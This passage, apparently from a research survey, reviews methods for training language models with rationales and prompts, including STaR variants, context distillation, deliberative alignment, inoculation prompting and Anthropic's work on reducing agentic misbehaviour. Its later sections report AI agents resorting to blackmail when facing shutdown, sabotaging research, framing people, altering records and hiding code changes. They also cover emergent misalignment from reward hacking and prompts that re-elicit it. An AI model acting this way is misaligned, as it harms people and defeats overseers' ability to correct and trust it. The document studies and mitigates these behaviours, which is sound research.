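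Their method, TRICE, maximizes the sum of log p(y | x) instead, which removes the extra factor. The rationale is a "latent variable", something that affects the answer but is missing from the data. The gradient for each question becomes

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x, y) ∇ log p(r | x),

with the sum over all possible rationales, assuming that each rationale fixes the answer. The training therefore needs rationales drawn from p(r | x, y), the distribution that a hint is supposed to provide.

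TRICE keeps one saved rationale for every training question. The first comes from a prompt that may include the answer. Each time the question comes up again, the model writes a new rationale without seeing the answer, which replaces the saved one only if it is correct. The model therefore always trains on a correct rationale once it has found one. An unaided rationale replaces the hinted one after 1/p(y | x) attempts on average, or about four for the question in the worked case.

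TRICE also uses the wrong attempts, to reduce random variation in the updates. Suppose the model gets 90% of its attempts right. A correct new rationale then gets a weight of only 0.1, because the model learns little from it. After a wrong attempt, the saved rationale gets a weight of 1 and the wrong one gets −0.9, which makes the model less likely to produce the wrong one again.

Before choosing this design, Phan and colleagues tried to train a "guide" that received the answer and wrote rationales leading to it. At first its rationales shrank until they were empty. Careful tuning kept them long, but the guide wrote almost exactly what the model would have written without the answer, then pasted the correct answer at the end. The KL divergence between the guide and the unhinted model was about 0.61 over all the reasoning and 42.5 over the final-answer part, so the guide was copying the answer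 rather than reasoning backwards from it. STaR prompts its model to rationalize instead of training a separate guide, so the measurement doesn't apply to it directly, but the courthouse rationale has the same fault.

Phan and colleagues compared the methods on PaLM 2-M, a mid-sized Google model, using GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks. They used prompt tuning, which trains a set of vectors placed before the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In the table, "rejection sampling" means writing several rationales without a hint and training on the correct ones. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

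| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 19.4 | 70.4 |
| Human rationales | 58.6 | not tested |
| STaR | 53.5 | 62.0 |
| Rejection sampling | 77.9 | 64.6 |
| TRICE | 74.7 | 72.8 |

On BIG-Bench Hard, where most tasks had only 150 training questions, STaR did worse than training on answers alone. Each round of STaR trains for many steps on one fixed set of rationales, and Phan and colleagues found that the model had practically memorized them, so the next round produced the same ones. On GSM8K, STaR had valid rationales for 80% of the training questions, while TRICE had them for 99%.

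The GSM8K results give little support to hints, since rejection sampling scored highest and used the answer only to check. Phan and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 1 without the harm that Zelikman and colleagues reported. They saw some correct answers with bad reasoning, but most tasks still improved, possibly because PaLM 2-M wrote better rationales than GPT-J from the start. If a model solves a question fairly often, sampling again seems to be a good substitute for the hint.

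### Training a verifier on the wrong attempts

STaR throws away failed attempts. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses them to train a second language model as a verifier, which scores solutions. In each round, the first model, the generator, writes 16 solutions to every training problem, and a program checks the final answers or, for coding problems, runs tests. The correct solutions go into the generator's training set, and all the solutions, right and wrong, go into the verifier's.

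Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the verifier on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. The score of a solution s to problem x is β log [V(s | x) / G(s | x)], where V and G are the probabilities of s under the verifier and a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. Training raises the score of the correct solution relative to the incorrect one. At test time, the generator writes many candidate solutions, and the program returns the one with the highest probability under the verifier.

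With versions of LLaMA 2 and CodeLLaMA, V-STaR beat earlier self-training and verification methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in coding. These gains came partly from extra computation at inference, since V-STaR chose the best of 64 candidates while the STaR-style baseline was scored on a single attempt. Majority voting is a fairer comparison because it also uses many candidates, returning the most common answer. V-STaR beat it too on GSM8K, though its lead began to shrink beyond 64 candidates.

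The verifier is trained on the same check of the final answer, so it does not solve the problem of bad reasoning. A solution that reaches the right answer by luck counts as correct, and the verifier learns to score it above an incorrect one. Hosseini and colleagues also trained the generator on only the correct solutions that the verifier scored highest, but found no substantial gain on the coding task they tested.

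V-STaR and several other successors to STaR omit the answer hint. *AdaSTaR* (2025), a paper on choosing training questions for these methods, describes a group of them that skip rationalization and sample more than two attempts per question. It also notes that some methods continue training from the previous round's model, while others return to the original model, as STaR did.

### Rationales for ordinary text

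All these methods need questions with known answers. *Quiet-STaR* instead uses the continuation of ordinary text as the answer. After every token of a web page, the model writes a short rationale, called a thought, between two special markers, then predicts the next few tokens. A small added network sets the weights for combining the predictions made with and without the thought, because at first the thoughts make predictions worse on balance.

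*Quiet-STaR* rewards a thought according to how much more probable it makes the real continuation than the average thought at the same point does. Training makes the thoughts that beat the average more likely. The model doesn't see the continuation while writing the thought, and training uses the continuation only to score it. In this respect *Quiet-STaR* resembles steps 1 and 2 of STaR more than rationalization.

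After this training on mathematical web pages, Mistral 7B, an openly available model, improved from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. It had no exemplars and no fine-tuning on either dataset, so this is stronger evidence of a general skill than STaR's gains on the datasets it trained on. However, the model still writes thoughts when it is tested, so the result does not show that it reasons better without them. The model also has to write many extra tokens for each one it outputs, and on average the thoughts hardly improve its predictions. They help mostly with tokens that are hard to predict, such as the name of a theorem that applies at that point in a proof.

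### Later hints and the cost to calibration

Researchers returned to answer hints to prepare models for reinforcement learning, where some later methods reuse a guided answer only if it earns a reward. In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt a question many times and comment on each attempt. They then joined wrong and right attempts into one long training example that shows the model checking its work and trying again. For one set of difficult mathematics and science questions, they added prompts that hint at the right answer. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on 1,000 of these examples averaged 42.1% on four harder tests, compared with 38.0% for reinforcement learning alone. The gain comes from the whole method, and the hints may account for little of it.

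Sprague and colleagues also used a version of STaR without hints as a baseline in a separate experiment, training a small model on correct attempts at one narrow kind of number puzzle. This lowered the model's average score over six kinds of task from 27.3% to 20.4%. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 30.2% with the STaR stage, 31.9% without it, and 35.7% with SkillFactory's examples instead.

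Training only on successes might also make a model overconfident. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EPICAR* by asking models whether their own answers were correct and using the probability of "yes" as their confidence. They grouped the answers by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, known as the expected calibration error. This error is zero when a model's accuracy matches its confidence at every level, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, for example.

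| Model | Error before STaR | Error after STaR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 |

Yeom and colleagues report that STaR severely harms calibration, but their figures show this only for Qwen-3-4B, where the calibration error nearly tripled while accuracy rose from 40.7% to 43.2%. On the other five models, the error changed little or fell slightly. Their remedy, EpiCaR, also trains the model to label its attempts as correct or incorrect, and it includes the failed attempts that STaR discards. This halved the error on Qwen-3-4B to 0.137 with about the same accuracy as STaR, but on the smallest model in each family the error was higher than after STaR. Their version of STaR gave no answer hints and trained only on correct attempts,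 so any loss of calibration came from this filtering.

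## Training with the prompt removed or kept, 2021 to 2026

STaR removes the mark showing the correct answer before it adds a question to the training data, so that the model trains on the kind of prompt it will receive in use. Developers can likewise remove any text that improves a model's responses, such as an instruction, an explanation or a set of safety rules, before training on those responses. They can also keep the text in the training prompt and remove it only at test time, which has nearly the opposite effect.

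### Context distillation

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted a language model to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They wrote 14 conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite and accurate, and put them before every query. This improved the model's behaviour, but the long prompt filled much of the model's context window and required extra computation. They therefore trained its effect into the model's weights, a technique they named context distillation.

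Let C be the 14 conversations and X a piece of text from a large corpus. The original model p₀ reads X after C, a copy p_θ reads X alone, and training minimizes

L(θ) = D( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ).

D is the KL divergence, so the copy's next-token probabilities move towards those the original has when C is in its prompt.

Fine-tuning on the conversations themselves would be simpler, but it would make texts like the prompt more probable, whereas distillation trains the model to continue as if it had just read the prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prompt that lists the numbers from 1 to 63. A model given this prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list does not predict 64 at the start of a new text, though it quickly continues the sequence if someone begins to count.

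On many of the tests, including one for toxic language, the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one. People who chatted with both preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost something. The distilled model's advantage over a model fine-tuned on the conversations also shrank a good deal when both received a short prompt at test time.

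Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, turned this into a general method for teaching tasks. The method uses two copies of the model: a teacher, which stays fixed, and a student, which is trained.

1. Draw a task input x, such as an addition problem.
2. Insert x into the teacher's template, which can add instructions, explanations or worked examples, and have the teacher write a response y.
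3. Apply a function f that keeps the part of y the student should learn. For addition, f discards the scratchpad and keeps the sum.
4. Insert x into the student's template, which has little or none of the added text, and train the student to produce f(y).

T and S are the two templates, and training maximizes the average of log p_θ(f(y) | S(x)). In practice, Snell and colleagues matched the teacher's next-token probabilities with a KL loss, which gives less noisy updates than training on sampled tokens alone. The table shows the student's scores without the added text. The first row uses Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer, and the other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

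| What the teacher had | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples for ten language tasks | 43.4 | 9.0 | 34.7 |
| Four examples of database queries | 27.7 | 0.3 | 22.1 |
| Eight examples of database queries | 28.2 | 0.3 | 27.9 |
| A scratchpad for eight-digit addition | 93 | 0 | 95 |

Fine-tuning directly on the same database examples gave only 13.4% with four examples and 18.9% with eight. A model apparently learns more from a few examples when it first uses them in its prompt to answer further questions and then trains on those answers.

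The addition result seems to conflict with that of Nye and colleagues, who trained models on scratchpads and then on direct answers and found no significant benefit from the first stage. Snell and colleagues also tried this order, and it reached 72%, well short of distillation. In distillation, though, f removes the steps, so the student never trained on them, and a calculator could have supplied nearly the same targets. The student learned to add without writing anything out, but its accuracy doesn't show whether it carries out the scratchpad's steps internally. The training transferred somewhat to other problems: after a larger model went through the same process, its accuracy rose from 1% to 17% on direct sums and from 17% to 30% on simple word problems that require adding two numbers.

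Snell and colleagues also tested explanations, which are closer to rationales. The language tasks come with notes on why certain example outputs are right or wrong. The teacher's prompt included the examples and these notes, while the student's included only the examples. For each of the ten tasks, they measured how much the notes improved the score when they were in the prompt, and how much distillation improved the student's score. The two gains had a correlation of 0.75. Some tasks did not benefit at all, and five of the ten were chosen because explanations had helped the teacher most on them. Distillation therefore seems to pass on an explanation's benefit mainly where the model can already use the explanation in its prompt.

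Snell and colleagues also showed that the student can attach what it learns to the wrong part of its prompt. They gave each of four tasks a number and trained the student to perform the task when it saw the number, without instructions. They then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. When each number always appeared with inputs from its own task, the student scored 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one, so it was mostly recognizing the task from its inputs and ignoring the number. After they mixed the inputs across all the numbers, it scored 70% with the right number and 16% with a wrong one.

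### Deliberative alignment

*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) calls safety and alignment instructions prime candidates for context distillation, since they must otherwise stay in the prompt for as long as the model is in use. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a version of this for the o-series models, which write a chain of thought before they answer.

OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then puts the relevant part of its safety specification into the system prompt, the developer's instructions placed before the user's message, and has the model respond to a request. The model's reasoning refers to the rules in the specification. A reward model with access to the specification filters the responses. OpenAI then deletes the specification from the prompts and trains the model on each request followed by the reasoning and the answer. Finally,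 OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring new responses.

In Snell's addition experiment, training removed the scratchpad and kept the answer. OpenAI's method keeps the rationale in the training target and removes only the rules from the prompt, so the model has to learn to recall the rules as well as apply them. In one example, a user asks in a simple letter code for an untraceable way to pay so that the police can't find him. The model decodes the message in its chain of thought, recalls that the policy forbids helping with wrongdoing, and refuses. Earlier methods used such rules only to label good and bad responses, so the model had to work out the rules from examples.

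OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while also refusing fewer harmless requests. The training also generalized to unfamiliar safety scenarios. But o1 differed from the other models in many ways besides the deleted specification, including the chance to reason before answering, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training rationales contributed. OpenAI later based GPT-5's safety training on the same method, with more emphasis on giving as much help as is safe.

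Researchers outside OpenAI have reproduced the method with open models. *STAR-1* (2025) wrote policies for eight categories of harm and gave them, along with the requests, to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to generate a training set of about a thousand examples.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used this approach to train six smaller models on reasoning from seven teacher models. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, and they were often inconsistent. For a significant share of the harmful requests that a student answered unsafely on one attempt, more than half of eight attempts were safe.

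Pathmanathan and Huang traced the unsafe answers by comparing each student's next-token probabilities before and after training, averaging the KL divergence over the prompt and the response. The divergence tended to be lower for unsafe responses, which suggests that the student was still acting much as it had before training when it gave them. A similar comparison of the models' internal activations separated safe from unsafe responses more clearly. Choosing the one of eight responses that least resembled the old model by this second measure cut successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but lowered scores on GSM8K by 7.6% and on a general knowledge test by 11.4%. The selection still helped after reinforcement learning.

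This correlation was found in models of at most 14 billion parameters that learned from rationales written by other models, whereas OpenAI describes a model training on its own rationales. Still, it is a good reason not to take a well-reasoned chain of thought as proof that the old behaviour has gone.

### Inoculation prompting

All these methods take a prompt that produces good behaviour and remove it from the loss prompt, so the behaviour becomes the default. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, do the reverse with bad behaviour. They add an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait, keep it in the loss prompt throughout fine-tuning, and remove it at test time.

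Such prompts, like "You always speak in Spanish", are instructions rather than rationales because they give no reasons. They are relevant here because only the text before the responses changes, which makes the effect of the loss prompt unusually easy to see.

| Method | Prompt that produced the responses | Loss prompt | Test prompt | Default behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | Instructions and question | Question | Question | Follows the missing instructions |
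| Deliberative alignment | Safety rules and request | Request | Request | Recalls the rules and reasons about them |
| Inoculation prompting | Any, since the responses already exist | Request for the unwanted trait, and question | Question | Seldom shows the trait |

In the simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to GSM8K questions in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on these answers used Spanish and capitals even in unrelated conversations. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 use capitals less than it otherwise would have, so the two traits were not perfectly separated.

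Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves training with less to change. This could work because of how fine-tuning updates a model's scores. The model scores each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, the update pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose a Spanish opening word has a probability of 0.01 after the question alone and 0.95 after the question with the instruction. The push is then proportional to 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. Training mostly teaches the capitals, because the instruction already makes Spanish likely and nothing in the prompt does the same for capitals.

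Two of their controls support this. The first concerned emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, but a similar instruction that only mentioned writing code did not. In the second, an inoculation prompt that relied on an invented fact worked only if the model had already learned the fact. So adding words to the prompt helps only if they bring out the trait.

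The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, cite a reduction of 75–90% in production reinforcement learning, where the misalignment came from reward hacking, in which the model learned to exploit flaws in how its work was scored.

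### Re-elicitation and narrower triggers

A model can still show a trait after being inoculated against it. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code" could make an inoculated model misbehave broadly, although they had never used that prompt in training and it asks only for bad code. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* that even "You write secure code" can do this.

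Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful advice, with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction before every example. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers to 1.2% of unrelated questions with no system prompt at test time, and to 48.1% with the training instruction restored. Some of that increase is presumably obedience to an explicit instruction to be malicious. It is more troubling that less direct prompts, requesting risky advice or unusual tips, also raised the rate.

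They then tried to predict which prompts would bring the behaviour back, using two measures of similarity. The first, calculated with a separate text model, was how closely a prompt's wording and meaning matched the training instruction. The second was how closely the fine-tuned model's internal state, just before it began to answer, matched its average state on the training examples. For misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter models, the rank correlation with how strongly a prompt triggered the behaviour was 0.67 for text and 0.89 for internal states. In a similar experiment with capital letters, it was −0.24 for text and 0.90 for internal states. Reading a prompt is therefore a poor way to judge whether it is safe. The study does not show that the internal similarity causes the behaviour to return, and it covers two behaviours in one family of models.

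Inoculating every example creates part of this problem, because the model is never trained on good behaviour under an ordinary prompt. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside a small share of examples (5% in their main experiments) that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They pair these examples with varied prompts that do not ask for the unwanted trait, and repeat the examples until they make up a quarter of the training. The remaining examples keep the inoculation prompt. This shows the model directly which behaviour belongs with which kind of prompt, much as mixing the inputs forced Snell's student to attend to the task numbers.

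Across six combinations of models and traits, this method reduced the unwanted trait under prompts that did not ask for it, including kinds of prompts absent from training. The models also kept more of the wanted trait than with ordinary inoculation. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the varied prompts account for part of the gain. Mistakenly putting a bad response under an ordinary prompt noticeably increased the unwanted trait, but mistakenly putting a good response under the inoculation prompt did little harm.

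An explicit request still brought the trait back. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried two methods, neither of which removes the trait completely. The first weakened the effect of such requests by adding good responses under the inoculation prompt. The second trained the model to show the trait mainly when the prompt also contained a password, which a developer could then strip from users' messages.

Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They train the adapter to produce the unwanted trait, attach it while a second adapter learns the task, and then remove the first. This works even when no instruction can produce the trait. In one test, the training answers were in French, encoded with a letter cipher the model did not know. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher, but with the adapters it learned French without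 reliably learning the cipher. The basic adapter also left fewer and weaker unexpected triggers, but the model kept less of the wanted trait than with inoculation prompting. The averages over nine experiments are too uncertain to rank the methods firmly.

The same effect could be a problem for hinted reinforcement learning that keeps the hint in the prompt used to compute the loss, because the behaviour the developer wants might remain dependent on that prompt.

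### Reasons in Claude's training responses

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, come closest to testing whether reasons in the training responses matter. They wanted to stop Anthropic's Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional tests. In one test, an AI agent learns that it faces shutdown and has material it could use to blackmail an engineer. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three of these tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

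The first training set contained about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) of scenarios similar to those in the test. In each, the model had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. A language model judge kept only the transcripts in which the model declined to use it. Training on these lowered the misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%, a small gain given how similar the scenarios were.

For the next sets, they added instructions to the system prompt while the model wrote its responses, then removed the instructions before training. The best version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about its uncertainty, reject deception, and leave final decisions to humans. They again kept only the transcripts in which the model declined. The resulting responses discussed the model's values and obligations more often, and training on them lowered the rate to about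 3%. This is context distillation with the rationale left in the response. These models had extended thinking turned off, so the reasons appeared in the visible answer.

| Training data | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22% |
| Safe actions, ordinary responses | 15% |
| Safe actions, responses written under the best added instructions | about 3% |
| The same method with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |

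Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The data fit that view, and limiting every set to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. But the added instructions changed the whole response. They asked for honesty and deference as well as careful thought, and could have changed the tone and the model's actions. The ordinary responses also included some reasons. In a published example, the model refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so "would compromise my integrity". Isolating the effect of the reasons would require pairs of responses that differ only in their reasons.

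In a variation related to inoculation, Kutasov and colleagues also put an instruction to stop at nothing before highly aligned responses and kept it there during training. They report that this lowered the misbehaviour rate further. Tan and colleagues' explanation fits this result too. A scrupulous response is more surprising after a ruthless instruction, so training on it changes the model more.

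Better test results after training on close imitations of the test are weak evidence of a general change, so the researchers preferred a dataset that looked very different from the test. In this dataset, users face ethical dilemmas and Claude advises them. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval, and Claude discusses the trade-offs but leaves the decision to the people responsible. Training on 3 million tokens of this "difficult advice" data improved the test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of close imitations, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

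The first drafts of these answers came from a prompt with added instructions to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should think and behave. Claude then rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%, so adding instructions at generation is not enough by itself. The content of the final response matters a great deal, although the rewriting, too, could have improved other parts of the answers besides the reasons.

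Kutasov and colleagues also put the principles into ordinary documents, such as invented blog posts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI. Training on a large set of these before the usual chat training lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The documents taught the contents of the constitution better than question-and-answer versions of the same material did. In a smaller model, the gains from this approach lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

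A shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases. The scores of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are weak evidence that good behavior transfers to new situations, because both models had trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. The tests cover a limited set of situations, and in later simulations Anthropic found other failures, including agents that altered records or hid a change to code.

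## Training with rationales compared with prompting, 2021 to 2026

When Kutasov and colleagues added instructions at generation, the reasons in Claude's responses changed, but so did everything else in the responses. Researchers who work on questions with known answers can control more of these differences by using the same questions and rationales throughout and varying only whether the model reads the rationales, learns to write them, or does neither.

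### Explanations as inputs, targets and priors

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, sort methods by where the explanation enters the calculation. Training on questions X with labels Y amounts to looking for the weights θ that maximize

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) p(θ).

An explanation can be added to the target Y or the input X. It can also shape the prior p(θ), which favours some models over others. For example, a developer can penalize a model for ignoring the words an explanation mentions, or turn the explanation into a rule that labels new sentences automatically.

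One piece of information can sometimes fill more than one role. If the only unknown is the slope of a line, a teacher can move the estimate to any value by adding one data point with a well-chosen label or by changing the prior. For language models, the roles are less interchangeable. The earlier studies that Hase and Bansal reviewed had found that using natural-language explanations as targets did not improve accuracy, so Hase and Bansal tested explanations only as inputs. Their case against using explanations as targets and their account of explanations as priors rest on argument and other people's results.

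Nobody has an explanation for a question that has just come in, so their model retrieves explanations of other questions from the training data. It computes

p(y | x) = Σ p(e | x) p(y | x, e),

where e is an explanation and the sum covers the few that the retriever ranks highest. In training, the model never receives a question's own explanation, which could give away the label and would be missing at test time.

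Their synthetic task uses lists of 20 numbers. One list begins with 962 and 1, and its explanation is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). This means that the label of any list beginning with 962 depends on whether the list has more 80s than 40s if its second number is 1, and on whether it has more 17s than 27s if its second number is 2. The training set has 5,000 lists and 500 explanations, so ten lists share each explanation.

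RoBERTa, an early language model, labelled about 62% of new number lists correctly without explanations and over 98% with retrieved ones. Training it on ten times as many lists without explanations raised accuracy only to 87.1%. But when the task had only a few different rules, the model inferred them from the lists and did as well as if it had been given them. Retrieval also worked only when a list was easy to link to its explanation. When the first number in the list was removed, accuracy dropped to 54.7%, close to guessing.

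In another test, the explanation contained only the two numbers that mattered, such as 80 and 40. Accuracy was only about 75%, even though a person would find this clearer than four numbers and a rule for choosing between them. Nothing indicated what the two extra numbers were for, and the model apparently never learned to use them. Hase and Bansal suggest that large models learn to interpret explanations during pretraining.

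On real data, Hase and Bansal found no significant gain from retrieved explanations. They tested e-SNLI and two datasets for classifying the relation between two entities in a sentence, with several sizes of training set. On all of e-SNLI, accuracy was 91.41% with retrieved explanations and 91.06% without, and the margin of error on the difference was 0.79 points. Doubling the number of labelled examples from 5,000 to 10,000 on one of the relation datasets added 1.28 points, which was significant. The experiments can't show why retrieval didn't help. The model may already have known what the explanations said, the retriever may have found nothing relevant, or the model may have been unable to interpret what was retrieved. Hase and Bansal expected models to need explanations less as they gained knowledge, but to get more out of them as they became better at reading.

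### Separate losses for labels and rationales

Shi and colleagues returned to using rationales as training targets, with larger models. They gathered 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 types of language-understanding task, such as detecting a writer's stance or deciding whether two questions ask the same thing. Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo, a large commercial model, was given the correct label in each prompt and wrote 252,507 rationales for these datasets. In a trial, including the label made the rationales considerably better, while a wrong label made them redundant and incoherent.

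They then trained Qwen1.5 chat models of four sizes in five ways. Three use the arrangements from the first section: the label alone (Label-Only), the rationale followed by the label (Reason), and the label followed by the rationale (Explain). The other two, Mix and Align, put labels and rationales in separate training examples, so the model learns to predict each from the input as a separate task.

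Mix and Align differ in how they compute the loss. The usual method averages over all the tokens in a batch. Suppose a label has 2 tokens and its rationale has 98. The label then accounts for 2% of the average, and the model can bring the loss down nicely by imitating the wording of rationales while it learns little about labels. Reason, Explain and Mix all have this problem. Align takes the average over label tokens and the average over rationale tokens separately and adds them:

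L = (1/ΣTᵢ) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (1/ΣTᵢ′) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), rᵢ),

where Tᵢ and Tᵢ′ are the lengths of the label and the rationale, and ℓ is the loss summed over the tokens of each. The two tokens of the label now carry as much weight as the 98 of the rationale. Shi and colleagues also tried other weightings, and equal weights worked best.

The table shows the average score over five tasks. "Direct" means the model gives the label immediately, and "rationale first" means it writes a rationale before the label.

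| Training | 0.5B, direct | 0.5B, rationale first | 7B, direct | 7B, rationale first | 32B, direct | 32B, rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.00 | 23.95 | 62.87 | 64.07 | 78.44 | 80.28 |
| Label-Only | 73.39 | not tested | 88.51 | not tested | 91.38 | not tested |
| Reason | not tested | 61.25 | not tested | 80.02 | not tested | 87.03 |
| Explain | 68.09 | not tested | 84.42 | not tested | 89.88 | not tested |
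| Mix | 70.47 | 64.13 | 86.98 | 81.96 | 90.99 | 89.94 |
| Align | 77.03 | 65.50 | 88.81 | 81.81 | 91.78 | 88.08 |

For the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, Reason scored 12 points below Label-Only. This gap could reflect both training and inference, since only Reason had to write a rationale at test time. The same Align model was tested with and without writing a rationale first, and it scored 11.5 points lower with one, so most of Reason's deficit probably arose at inference. Comparing Explain with Label-Only better measures the effect of the shared loss in training, because Explain also gives its label first. Explain scored 5.3 points lower.

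Writing a rationale hurt the trained models mainly because it gave them more chances to misread. For each of two tasks, annotators examined 200 questions that the 7-billion-parameter Align model got right when it answered directly but wrong after it wrote a rationale. Most of the errors came from misunderstanding the text, not from faulty logic. The rationales commented on the whole passage, while the label usually depended on one part of it. The drop in score from writing a rationale shrank as model size increased, from 11.5 points to 7.0 and then 3.7.

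Align's direct score is the relevant measure of transfer because neither the prompt nor the response contains a rationale at test time. It beat Label-Only by 3.6 points in the smallest model and by 0.3 and 0.4 points in the two larger models in the table. Earlier work by Camburu and colleagues and by Nye and colleagues looked for such a gain and found none. Align was also the only method that consistently beat Label-Only, so the shared loss may partly explain the earlier failures, at least where the model learned labels and explanations together.

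The gains were larger on tasks that the model had not trained on. Shi and colleagues trained on every task except one, tested direct answers on the one left out, and averaged the gains over four such tasks.

| Model size | No training | Label-Only | Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.3 | 35.8 | 43.9 |
| 1.8B | 40.7 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 7B | 62.0 | 73.2 | 74.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter Align model beat an untrained model ten times its size on two of the four tasks. Rationales explain only part of this result, because the Label-Only model of the same size also beat the larger model on one of those tasks. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Align's advantage again shrinks as the models grow.

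Two other differences could explain some of the gain. Align goes through every question twice, once for the label and once for the rationale, so it uses more computation per question than Label-Only. The rationales also came from a much stronger model, so they could have passed on facts about language unrelated to reasoning. A control in which Hunyuan wrote other text of the same length about each question would help separate these effects.

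### Accuracy and calibration on 18 tasks

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, compared Reason with Label-Only on a wider range of tasks. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 English datasets, with 20,000 training examples for each. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer.

Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four sets of mathematics problems and also helped on two sets of school science questions. But accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 datasets. The losses persisted with other models, learning rates and prompts for writing the rationales. They also persisted when two stronger models replaced GPT-3.5 in writing the rationales, so poor rationales were probably not the whole problem.

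To test whether the extra tokens lowered accuracy, Zhu and colleagues replaced each rationale with an equally long run of meaningless placeholder tokens. Accuracy returned to the Label-Only level, so the content of the rationales had caused the drop. They then examined 100 questions that the Label-Only model got right and the rationale-trained model got wrong. The reasoning was illogical in 57, missed the point in 18, and merely restated the question in 23. In the other two, the reasoning was sound but the conclusion was wrong.

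In one dataset, the task is to categorize questions. For "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?", the model's rationale was that the question was about a position, so it chose "entity". The correct category was "human beings". The rationale was reasonable, but the dataset follows a convention that is easier to learn from many labelled examples than to derive from the question. Such conventions are probably a common reason that rationales hurt performance in classification.

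The model that trained on rationales also wrote them at test time, as in the Reason condition of Shi and colleagues. The placeholder test doesn't separate the effect of training on rationales from the effect of writing them at test time, since it removes the rationales from both stages. Giving each model the same number of examples doesn't equalize the training either, because an example with a rationale contains many more tokens to learn from.

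Zhu and colleagues also measured reliability. They sampled ten responses to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. On 12 datasets, calibration error was lower after training with rationales than after training with labels alone. On the five datasets with the largest improvement, the average error was 0.506 with labels and 0.059 with rationales. A model prompted with rationales before any fine-tuning had an average error of 0.105, so on these tasks training with rationales prevented the overconfidence that fine-tuning usually causes.

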